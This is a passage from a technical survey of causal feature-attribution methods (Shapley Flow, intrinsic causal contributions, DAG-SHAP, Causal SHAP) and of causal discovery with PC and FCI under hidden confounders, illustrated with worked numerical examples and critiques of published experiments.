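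Martin and Haufe ran a test on real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph, predicting the level of one of them, PKA. Two others, PKC and P38, are connected with PKA through colliders. High levels of P38 often received negative conditional Shapley values, and PKC's values were mixed or negative, although PKC on its own has a slight positive association with PKA. The cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the single-feature associations.

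This is weaker evidence than the BMI simulation, because nobody knows the correct attributions for the proteins. Martin and Haufe themselves consider the comparison measure insufficient, so closeness to it cannot show that the values are right. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires two trained models for each combination of a feature and a coalition.

### Should a suppressor receive zero?

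An objection to giving X1 an attribution of zero is that the model uses X1. In f = x2 − x1, raising the X1 entry by 1 lowers the prediction by 1, and leaving X1 out would make the predictions worse. In the breakfast example, a clerk who enters 60 instead of 20 for carbohydrate intake changes the predicted probability of diabetes from 96% to 3%. An attribution of zero would not help an engineer find that error.

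Martin and Haufe can reply that they want to attribute the outcome rather than the prediction. A patient should not conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes, and zero is a good attribution if the question is whether breakfast indicates the disease. But they also recommend their approach for checking models, and the objection is right for that purpose. They suggest that users could treat the prediction as an estimate of the outcome. This seems to work better the more accurate the model is, but even the perfect predictor x2 − x1 depends on an input that receives zero.

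They also mention the more careful option of adding the prediction to the causal graph as a separate variable, with an arrow from each feature the model uses. X1 then has a direct arrow to the target. For the case x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, observing X1 after setting X2 lowers the expected prediction from 3 to 2, so X1 receives −0.5. This removes the objection, but it also removes the main reason for using cc-Shapley values. Causal Shapley values also give X1 −0.5 here, and they add up to the full prediction of 2, while the cc-Shapley values add up to only 1.25.

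## Attributing to arrows and to each variable's own noise

In the chain from season to temperature to rental forecast, the actual season raises the expected forecast by 8. Entering the actual temperature instead of the average one raises it by 20. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 28, while the forecast is 20 above average. An attribution with one number per feature that must add up to 20 can't include both. For example, the season's causal Shapley value is 4, half of its effect.

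Some methods avoid this conflict by crediting the arrows of the causal graph or each variable's noise instead of the features. A variable's noise is the part of its value that its causes do not determine.

### Sending values along arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) treats each arrow as a channel that carries a variable's current value to the next variable. It compares the case being explained with a background case, such as a typical patient. If an arrow is missing, the variable at its tip keeps using the background value of the variable at its tail.

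For the chain X1 → X2 → f, we first have to add the noise. X2 = 0.8·X1 + U2, so x1 = 1 accounts for only 0.8 of x2 = 2, and the noise U2 must be 1.2. We therefore draw U2 as a node with an arrow to X2, and U1, which equals 1, as a node with an arrow to X1. X1 also has an arrow to f, because the season is an input that the model happens to ignore. All background values are 0. Shapley Flow then works as follows:

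1. Send the actual value of one noise node along its arrow and recompute the variable it reaches.
2. Pass the new value along that variable's outgoing arrows, one at a time, and follow each path to the output before starting the next.
3. Credit every arrow on a path with the change in the output that the path produced.
4. Repeat for the other noise nodes, and average over all orders in which the nodes can use their outgoing arrows.

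Sending U1 = 1 raises X1 to 1, X2 to 0.8 and the output to 8. The arrows U1 → X1, X1 → X2 and X2 → f each receive 8. Sending U2 = 1.2 then raises X2 to 2 and the output to 20, so U2 → X2 receives 12 and X2 → f receives another 12. The arrow X1 → f receives 0. Because everything is linear, sending U2 first gives the same credits.

An arrow's credit also shows what would happen if that link broke. Without X1 → X2, the temperature would be 1.2 and the forecast would drop by 8 to 12.

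### Moving the boundary of the model

Wang and colleagues define a boundary that divides the graph into the world and the model. The sources are on the world's side and the output is on the model's side. If we move the boundary towards the sources, the "model" includes more of the mechanisms that produce its inputs. The credits of the arrows that cross the boundary always add up to the same total:

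| Treated as the world | Arrows that cross the boundary | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| U1, U2 | U1 → X1, U2 → X2 | 8, 12 |
| U1, U2, X1 | X1 → X2, X1 → f, U2 → X2 | 8, 0, 12 |
| U1, U2, X1, X2 | X1 → f, X2 → f | 0, 20 |

The last row contains the marginal Shapley values, and the first row matches the asymmetric values. So 0 and 20 are attributions for the program, while 8 and 12 are attributions for a larger system in which the season also determines part of the temperature. Wang and colleagues extend this to conditional values without a causal graph by adding an imputed copy of every feature and counting the imputation as part of the model.

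They require an arrow to receive the same credit whichever boundary it crosses. Otherwise, drawing more of a model's internal structure could change the credit of arrows further upstream. Step 2 therefore follows each path to the output before starting another. They prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that meets this requirement and versions of efficiency, linearity and the null-player property for arrows. As with the requirements of Jung and colleagues, the proof does not establish whether the underlying comparison, here between actual and background values, is the right one.

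Conservation of flow follows from the same requirement. If we move the boundary past X2, its incoming arrows stop crossing the boundary and its outgoing arrows start crossing it. All other crossing arrows keep their credit, and the total stays the same, so the credit entering X2 must equal the credit leaving it. In the chain, credit of 8 + 12 enters X2 and 20 leaves.

The recursive Shapley value of Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021) also conserves credit across boundaries, but divides it from the top down. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as first dividing the credit among the variables that have no causes, then passing it down the graph. A parent's credit is settled before its children's and does not depend on them.

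### Direct and total effects in the experiments

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on linear models. One dataset came from random graphs with ten nodes. The other was a US nutrition survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements, used to predict survival. The table shows the average absolute error over 1,000 test cases:

| Method | Direct effect, nutrition | Direct effect, synthetic | "Indirect" effect, nutrition | "Indirect" effect, synthetic |
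|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reference for the direct effect is the feature's coefficient times its difference from the background value. In a linear model, this equals the credit of the feature's arrow to the output. The reference for the "indirect" effect is the whole change in the output when someone sets the feature, including the direct part, which equals the credit of all the feature's outgoing arrows. Shapley Flow therefore had to score zero in every column. Each of the other methods supplied only one number per feature, which was compared with both references. In the chain, the references are 0 and 20 for the direct effects and 8 and 20 for the "indirect" effects. The second pair adds up to 28, so no attribution that adds up to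 20 could match it.

Another example from the nutrition data uses an XGBoost model and compares a 40-year-old with a background person aged 35. Age raises the predicted risk of death by 0.10 according to marginal values and by 0.16 according to asymmetric values. Conditional values give −0.26, as if being older were protective. This happens because the person's low serum magnesium suggests someone older than 40, so when magnesium comes first, learning the actual age lowers the expected risk. Shapley Flow shows the arrows from age to the prediction and from age to blood pressure separately, which explains why the marginal and asymmetric values differ.

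These arrows come from a causal graph that Wang and colleagues drew themselves and call an oversimplification. They fitted a separate XGBoost model to predict each variable from its causes and treated the remaining variation as independent noise.

### Crediting the noise directly

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, credit only the noise terms. They had posted a first version of this method in 2020. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise. If we substitute these functions into one another, we can write the target in terms of the noise alone. For the chain,

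f = 10·X2 = 10·(0.8·U1 + U2) = 8·U1 + 10·U2.

Intrinsic causal contribution divides the uncertainty about the target, measured over the whole population, among the variables' noise terms. The noise terms are the players, and a coalition's value is how much knowing its members reduces the uncertainty, measured as variance or entropy. The usual Shapley formula then averages each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms can be added.

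In the chain, U1 has variance 1 and U2 has variance 0.36. The prediction has variance 64·1 + 100·0.36 = 100, so X1 receives 64 and X2 receives 36. Janzing and colleagues show that in the linear case their measure reduces to a simple analysis of variance like this one. Gnasso's conditional importance for the same features was 32 and 68, because it also counts the order in which temperature comes first, where the season adds nothing. For the single case, the same substitution gives 8·1 + 10·1.2, so X1 receives 8 and X2 receives 12.

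X2 gets credit only for what X1 does not determine. If the correlation is r instead of 0.8, the contributions are 100·r² for X1 and 100·(1 − r²) for X2. At r = 1, temperature (X2) is an exact copy of season (X1) and gets no credit, although it is the only input the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested a similar chain of four identical variables, where only the last one affects the model. Shapley Flow gives full credit to every arrow along the path, while the intrinsic contribution method gives all the credit to the first variable.

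To interpret these contributions causally, Janzing and colleagues use structure-preserving interventions. Unlike do(X2 = 2), such an intervention keeps the arrow from X1 to X2. It sets X2 to 0.8·x1 plus a newly drawn noise value, so X2 still responds to the season and the joint distribution of the data doesn't change. X2's own contribution is the variation these draws produce in the forecast.

PyWhy's software guide, *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, explains the idea with trains. Train C's departure depends on when train B arrives. If B is late only because it waited for train A, B contributes nothing of its own to C's delay, and the delay is attributed to A. But if the railway sent B off without waiting, C would leave on time. A zero contribution therefore means that the delay did not start with B, but changing B can still prevent it.

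*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to neural networks and relates it to Sobol' indices, an older way of dividing a function's variance among its inputs.

The measure requires more than a causal graph, because the data may not determine how the noise acts. Suppose X1 causes X2, both are fair 0/1 variables, and they are independent in the data. We want to explain X2's variance, which is 1/4. One rule is X2 = U2, where the noise U2 is also a fair 0/1 variable. Then X1 contributes 0 and U2 contributes 1/4. Another rule is that X2 equals 1 exactly when X1 and U2 differ. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict X2, but knowing both determines it, so each contributes 1/8. Both rules produce the same data, and even an experiment that sets X1 could not distinguish them.

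Shapley Flow has the same problem once we add noise nodes. For a continuous variable, Wang and colleagues take the noise to be the difference between the actual and predicted values. For a discrete one, they compare a uniform random number with the predicted probabilities. In this example, that amounts to choosing the first rule, which is convenient but not required by the data.

### Do flow methods ignore intermediate variables?

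Sun and colleagues object that in both flow methods, only variables without incoming arrows can contribute credit of their own, while intermediate variables just pass on what they receive. They also object that the features' credits do not add up to the total.

The first objection is correct if the graph has no noise nodes. In the chain, X2 would then receive 8 from X1 and pass on 8, and nothing would account for the other 12. The introductory example in Wang and colleagues' paper may have encouraged this objection, because its graph has season, rain, a sprinkler and wet pavement but no noise nodes, and the season determines everything else. However, their uniqueness proof and their experiments on real data give every variable a noise node. With U2 in the graph, X2 receives the other 12 from U2, so the objection fails. Adding noise nodes should also work for recursive Shapley values, since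 a noise node is a variable without causes.

The second objection depends on how we turn arrow credits into feature credits. Adding up the credits on the outgoing arrows of X1 and X2 gives 8 + 20 = 28, because the 8 that passes through both features is counted twice. Adding up the credits on the arrows from the noise nodes instead gives 8 + 12 = 20.

To remedy this, Sun and colleagues propose DAG-SHAP, which also intervenes on arrows. Fixing an arrow makes the variable at its tip use the actual value of the variable at its tail, without changing the tail variable's other arrows. The method fixes all arrows into a variable before any arrow out of it, and a feature's credit is the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows. In the chain, fixing X1 → X2 raises the expected forecast from 0 to 8, and fixing X2 → f raises it to 20. X1 and X2 therefore receive 8 and 12, as in Shapley Flow with noise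 nodes. The two methods agree whenever the model and the causal mechanisms are linear, because a variable's expected value already reflects its causes when its outgoing arrows are fixed, so fixing them adds only the effect of its own noise.

They can differ when features interact. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, X1 and U2 are uniform between 0 and 1, X2 = X1·U2, and the output is X1·X2. Take the case x1 = x2 = 1, and compare its output of 1 with the population average of 1/6:

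| Method | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, with X1 before X2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley Flow, from the noise nodes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| DAG-SHAP | 5/12 | 5/12 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 5/6 and gives X2 credit of its own. The asymmetric values are lower for X1 because X1 always comes first, so it never gets credit for what it adds once X2's noise is known. Sun and colleagues rightly criticise asymmetric values for this, but the criticism does not apply to Shapley Flow.

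The main worked example for DAG-SHAP has a mistake in its baseline. X1 and U2 are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now X2 = X1 + U2, and the output is the larger of X1 and X2. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the example gives X1 a credit of 3/2 and X2 a credit of 1/2. The stated reason is that X1 deserves more because it also affects X2. But the calculation starts from an output of 0 and then lets U2 average 1/2 as soon as X1 is fixed, which credits that 1/2 to X1. Each feature would receive 1 if U2 started at 0 and stayed there until its turn, or 1/2 if the comparison used population averages throughout. Equal credit makes sense because the output always equals X1 + U2 and both are at their maximum.

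### The tests of DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four other methods on synthetic data, census data and the wage data from the earlier test of instrumental variables. These are the average absolute errors with a neural network:

| Method | Synthetic | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
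| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also had the smallest errors with XGBoost. For the benchmark, Sun and colleagues split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, then calculated asymmetric causal values. Ordering the copies on the split graph is the same as ordering the arrows, so the benchmark values are essentially DAG-SHAP values. DAG-SHAP's errors therefore come from estimation, while the other methods' errors also come from defining attribution differently.

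The comparison leaves out both flow methods on the grounds that every feature in these datasets has its own contribution. But a graph for Shapley Flow needs noise nodes in exactly this case, and adding them would have made the comparison possible. The results therefore do not show that DAG-SHAP improves on Shapley Flow.

DAG-SHAP has the advantage of needing only the distribution of each variable given its causes, so it gives the same answer under both rules in the example with 0/1 variables. It can also handle fairly large graphs. With 100 features and 200 arrows, explaining one case with 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads. The printed pseudocode could not have run this fast, because it draws random orders and discards the invalid ones, and only about one order in 9^25 is valid on that graph. A working program therefore has to construct valid orders directly.

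### When a hidden cause enters two noise terms

All these methods assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, and a latent confounder violates this assumption. In the earlier example of obesity (X1) and sleep apnoea (X2), suppose that a hidden predisposition affects both and that the causal part of the 0.8 slope is a = 0.3. X1 has no observed causes, so its noise is X1 itself. The noise of X2 is X2 − 0.3·X1. Both noise terms include the effect of the predisposition, so they have a covariance of 0.5.

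The variance of the prediction f = 10·x2 now has three parts: 9 from the noise of X1, 61 from the noise of X2, and 30 from their covariance. Intrinsic causal contribution has no rule for assigning the 30 to one variable, because the covariance comes from a cause that both noises share. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the arrow X1 → X2 should carry 3, which leaves 17 for the noise of X2. But some of that 17 comes from the predisposition, which also affects X1.

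An analyst who doesn't know about the predisposition would not notice any of this, because a regression of X2 on X1 gives a slope of 0.8 and leaves residuals uncorrelated with X1. Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP would then return 8 and 12, and intrinsic causal contribution would return 64 and 36, whatever the value of a.

We could draw the predisposition as a separate node, which would make the remaining noise terms independent. With the equations used earlier for this graph, the predisposition would account for about 68 of the 100 units of variance, the remaining noise in X1 for 2 and the remaining noise in X2 for 30. Shapley Flow would have arrows from the predisposition to both features, and the recursive method would start by giving the predisposition its share. But nobody has recorded its value for this case. Even if an experiment revealed a and corrected the credit of X1 → X2 to 3, we still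 wouldn't know how much of the 17 is due to the predisposition.

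## Learning the graph from data when causes may be hidden

Causal Shapley values, do-Shapley values and Shapley Flow all require a causal graph as input. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* learns the mechanisms from data but still assumes that the graph is known. If the graph is unknown, one could try to learn it from the data used to train the model. Learning causal graphs from data is called causal discovery.

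The two-feature example shows why learning the graph from data is difficult. Heskes and colleagues compare a chain, a fork and a latent confounder that fit the same data equally well, but X1's causal value is 4 for the chain and 0 for the other two.

*FADO* calculates how large the resulting error must be in a similar case. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.6. If X causes Y, moving X from −1 to 1 raises Y by 1.2 on average. If Y causes X, moving X does not change Y. Any estimate that uses only the data must therefore be wrong by at least 0.6 under one of the two graphs.

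### What independences reveal

With more variables, graphs can differ in the independences they imply. In the chain X1 → X2 → X3, X1 and X3 are correlated but conditionally independent given X2, meaning that among cases with the same X2, neither carries any information about the other. The fork X1 ← X2 → X3 and the reversed chain X1 ← X2 ← X3 imply the same independence, so we can't distinguish these three graphs by testing for independence. In the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, however, X1 and X3 are independent until we condition on X2.

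The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this difference:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if a statistical test finds them independent, either outright or given some set of other variables.
3. If X1 and X3 both have lines to X2 but not to each other, and the set that made them independent did not include X2, turn both lines into arrows pointing at X2.
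4. Direct any other line for which only one direction avoids a loop or a new collider.

Some lines may remain undirected, so the result represents a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

PC assumes that the graph has no loops and that effects never cancel out exactly, so every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. It also assumes causal sufficiency, which means the data include every common cause of the variables.

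### How Causal SHAP uses the learned graph

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine PC with Shapley values. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn a graph of the features and the outcome with PC.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow with IDA, a method that calculates the possible effects for the different graphs in the equivalence class. Multiply the mean strengths along each path from feature i to the outcome and add up the paths to get the total effect Wi.
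3. Calculate Shapley values with the causal value function, drawing each missing feature from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a linear regression on its parents. Multiply the value for feature i by γi = |Wi| / Σ|Wj|.
4. Multiply all the results by the same number so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

Suppose the outcome in the chain is 10·X2 plus noise and the method has the right graph. The total effects are 8 for X1 and 10 for X2, and the causal Shapley values are 4 and 16. Weighting and rescaling change the Shapley values to 3.3 and 16.7.

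But PC could not distinguish this graph from the fork using only X1, X2 and the outcome, because both graphs imply the same independences. IDA would return 8 and 0 as possible effects of X1, and averaging the possible effects hides this difference.

### The tests of Causal SHAP

Ng and colleagues used two synthetic datasets of 1,000 rows each. In the first, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and also coffee drinking, which has no effect on the risk. Their benchmark was ordinary SHAP applied without the coffee feature:

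| Feature | Benchmark | Causal SHAP | Kernel SHAP | Independent SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 | 3.95 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Coffee | Left out | 0 | 1.95 | 1.82 |

Ng and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 1.6357 for Independent SHAP, the next best method. These figures are actually sums of squared errors for smoking and stress. The root mean squared errors would be about 0.09 and 0.90, so Causal SHAP is still well ahead.

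Causal SHAP's zero for coffee is correct for the risk of cancer but probably not for the model. Independent SHAP ignores correlations between features, so its value of 1.82 suggests that the trained model responds to the coffee input, which an engineer who relied on Causal SHAP would miss.

In the second dataset, diet and sleep affect body mass index (BMI), which affects both mental health and cardiovascular risk. Causal SHAP gave diet 0.24 and sleep 2.24, compared with benchmark values of 0.55 and 3.64. It was again the closest of the six methods, but the benchmark left out BMI, and this omission favours methods that credit indirect causes. Both datasets also suit PC unusually well because they contain no hidden causes and each has a collider with independent causes, which lets PC direct every arrow.

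The real datasets covered irritable bowel syndrome (368 people, 31 features) and colorectal cancer (22,901 people, 21 features). Ng and colleagues had no correct attributions for these, so they used an insertion test, which gives the model the features one at a time, from most to least important. The table shows AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with the condition above one without it, with standard deviations over five runs:

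| Method | Irritable bowel syndrome | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal SHAP | 0.859 ± 0.023 | 0.627 ± 0.019 |
| On-manifold (conditional) | 0.859 ± 0.024 | 0.624 ± 0.013 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.855 ± 0.028 | 0.626 ± 0.015 |
| Independent SHAP | 0.853 ± 0.033 | 0.589 ± 0.034 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.827 ± 0.036 | 0.587 ± 0.026 |
| Asymmetric | 0.823 ± 0.036 | 0.618 ± 0.017 |

Causal SHAP came first on both datasets, but by less than 0.001 each time. The insertion test also measures how well the top features predict, and a feature can predict well without being a cause. The results therefore do not show that PC found the right graph.

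### Does the weighting keep the Shapley properties?

Ng and colleagues state that Causal SHAP keeps the three properties that Lundberg and Lee required. Local accuracy, which corresponds to efficiency, holds because the last step would make almost any set of numbers add up to the right total. The other two properties are harder to keep.

In a simple example, two independent features have mean 0, the model is f = 8·x1 + 2·x2, and the outcome follows the same formula plus noise. Causal SHAP's weights are then 0.8 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 4, each feature contributes 8 whichever is added first, so its marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values are all 8. Causal SHAP multiplies these values by the weights to get 6.4 and 1.6, then doubles both to reach the total of 16, which gives x1 12.8 and x2 3.2.

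This violates symmetry because the features contribute equally in every order. It also violates linearity because each feature receives 8 if we explain 8·x1 and 2·x2 as separate models with the same weights.

Consistency also fails. It requires that a feature's attribution not decrease if its contributions stay the same or grow. If we replace the model with 8·x1, X1 still contributes 8 in both orders, but its attribution falls from 12.8 to 8. Ng and colleagues prove consistency only for the values before rescaling and say the extension to the final values is easy to see.

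Rescaling can even reverse the signs of the contributions. If x2 is −5 instead of 4, the contributions are 8 and −10, which sum to −2. The weighted contributions are 6.4 and −2, which sum to 4.4, so rescaling multiplies them by −2/4.4. X1 raised the prediction but receives −2.9, and X2 lowered the prediction but receives 0.9.

The weights are also unnecessary for crediting indirect causes. The causal value function already includes each feature's effect on the others, so multiplying by the size of a feature's effect counts that effect twice.

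### A hidden cause that PC turns into an arrow

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no hidden variables. To see what can go wrong, return to obesity (X1) and sleep apnoea (X2), with a hidden predisposition Z that affects both. Obesity itself has no effect on sleep apnoea. Add a third feature, nasal congestion (X3), which worsens sleep apnoea but has no connection with obesity:

X1 = √0.8·Z + U1

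X2 = √0.8·Z + 0.4·X3 + U2

The noise terms give both features variance 1, and the correlation between obesity and sleep apnoea is again 0.8. With enough data, PC proceeds as follows:

1. Obesity and congestion are independent, so PC removes the line between them.
2. Both are correlated with sleep apnoea, whatever else we condition on, so those lines stay.
3. PC did not need sleep apnoea to make the other two independent, so it concludes that X1 → X2 ← X3.

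The learned graph correctly includes the arrow from congestion but is wrong to include the one from obesity. For the model f = 10·x2 and a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and x3 = 0, the graph implies that setting obesity (X1) to 1 raises the expected prediction by 8. Obesity therefore receives a causal Shapley value of 4 instead of 0, and sleep apnoea (X2) receives 16 instead of 20. Causal SHAP would reduce obesity's incorrect value from 4 to 3.3.

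No independence test would reveal the mistake, because the wrong graph implies the same independences as the true one. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that a graph fitted only to the observed variables may lose its causal meaning when causes are hidden.

### Arrows that allow for hidden causes

An algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) also starts from tests of independence but allows for hidden common causes. It produces a partial ancestral graph, which uses different marks for what the tests do and do not settle. Caetano, Arone and Maciel (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs*, explain four of them:

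- X1 → X2: X1 is a cause of X2, possibly through other variables.
- X1 ↔ X2: a hidden common cause links them, and neither causes the other.
- X1 ∘→ X2: X2 does not cause X1, but X1 may cause X2 or share a hidden cause with it.
- X1 ∘–∘ X2: the tests do not settle whether either causes the other.

For the three features above, FCI returns X1 ∘→ X2 ←∘ X3. This graph implies nothing false about obesity, but it leaves open whether obesity should receive credit.

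A fourth feature can settle this. Suppose the distance to the nearest gym (X4) affects obesity but has no other connection with sleep apnoea. If obesity worsened sleep apnoea, distance would be correlated with sleep apnoea too. The two are uncorrelated in this example, so FCI rules out an arrow from obesity to sleep apnoea and returns X1 ↔ X2. Obesity's causal value is then 0 in every compatible graph.

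With limited data, a test can miss a weak correlation, so FCI can rule out a real effect. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses FCI because causal sufficiency is hard to guarantee, but still treats the learned graphs as hypotheses.

### Explaining an image classifier with FCI

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, apply FCI to models that take images as input. Because a single pixel rarely means much to a person, they explain the models' outputs in terms of interpretable features, such as the shape of a bird's wing or a finding on an X-ray.

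This makes hidden causes a problem even for predictions. When the features are the model's own inputs, nothing else can affect the output except through them. But a wing's shape affects the output only through the pixels, and the lighting, which may not have been recorded, can affect it the same way. Sani and colleagues run FCI on the interpretable features together with the model's output, imposing only the constraint that the output cannot cause the features.

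Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated black-and-white images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and triangles. Circles and horizontal bars make triangles more likely, and vertical bars make horizontal bars more likely. They built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, and it labelled 77.89% of 20,000 images correctly. They then left horizontal bars out of the data for FCI, which made horizontal bars a hidden common cause of triangles and the classifier's output.

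FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. It linked triangles to the output with a two-headed arrow, which showed that adding a triangle would not change the classification and that a relevant feature was missing. Circles made this inference possible, as the distance to the gym did, because they make triangles more likely and so would be associated with the output if triangles affected it.

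Sani and colleagues also studied a pneumonia classifier on 240 chest X-rays. They ran FCI on 100 resampled versions of the data, using seven findings that text-mining software had extracted from radiologists' reports. FCI most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lungs as causes or possible causes of the output. These results are medically plausible, but the true causes of this classifier's output are unknown.

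Both experiments produce a set of possible causes for the classifier's behaviour in general. Unlike a Shapley division, this set assigns no amounts to the causes, so nothing adds up to the prediction for a particular image. If the data contain few independences, FCI may leave almost every edge mark undetermined.

### Reporting more than one graph

When the data are compatible with several graphs, attributions could still be useful if we calculated them for each one. In the earlier comparison for f = 10·x1 + 10·x2, X1's causal value is 2 for the fork, 14 for the chain and in between for the latent confounder, but X2's value is larger than X1's in all three graphs. An analyst who could rule out other explanations of the correlation could report this ranking without knowing which of the three graphs is right.

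Ng and colleagues list both FCI and combining several possible graphs as future work. Caetano and colleagues already calculate bounds that hold for every causal model compatible with a partial ancestral graph. They use these bounds to rank the possible causes of a failure in systems such as power grids, not to divide a prediction among features. Bounds on every coalition value would give bounds on the Shapley values, but these could be wider than necessary because the bounds for different coalitions may come from different graphs, whereas the same graph has to apply to all coalitions.

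*FADO* trains a neural network on simulated datasets with known causal effects. For a new dataset, the network gives a single estimate instead of a range, and this estimate approximates the average effect over compatible causal models. The weights in this average depend on the training simulations. If the chain, fork and confounder had equal weights, X1's average causal value for f = 10·x2 would be 1.3, which is not the correct value under any of the three.

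The targets in *FADO* are effects on the outcome, not Shapley values. The following table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects across 500 simulated causal models per column, each with five features:

| Method | Linear, normal noise | Linear, non-normal noise | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
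| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| FCI | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The discovery method LiNGAM assumes linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden causes, and it is almost perfect when these assumptions hold. PC did slightly worse than SHAP, which uses no graph, so a learned graph does not necessarily bring attributions closer to causal effects. The comparison is probably unfair to FCI, because it requires one number per feature even when FCI does not determine an edge's direction. It also favours FADO, whose training data came from the same families of causal models.

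In another test, FADO estimated that noisy copies of a hidden confounder had average effects of 0.34 to 0.81 standard deviations of the outcome. They had no true effect, and the estimates from an ordinary multiple regression were closer to zero.

### How much a wrong arrow matters

For f = 10·x1 + 10·x2, removing the arrow from the chain changes X1's causal value from 14 to 10, while reversing it changes the value to 2. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, found a similar pattern in a much larger network. Their method follows gradients along a causal graph and does not calculate Shapley values. They simulated gene activity and scored how well the attributions identified the genes that drove it. The score was 97.8 with the correct graph. Changing arrows among the driving genes gave these scores:

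| Share of arrows changed | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

The hidden predisposition makes obesity and sleep apnoea strongly correlated, so a regression gives the false arrow from obesity to sleep apnoea a strength of 0.8. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because the method learns a strength near zero for them, but this explanation does not cover that arrow. For asymmetric Shapley values, even an arrow of strength zero can matter, as the XOR example showed.

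*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) found that attributions for census data changed when a detailed causal graph replaced a coarse order of groups. It argues that some sensitivity to the graph is desirable, because attributions should change when the causal assumptions really differ.

Testing a graph against the data can miss a serious mistake. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) simulated online sales in which page views affected the conversion rate and a third measure affected both. A Shapley-based method that treated the three as independent picked the wrong causes of a change in revenue, and the software's built-in test did not reject the oversimplified graph.
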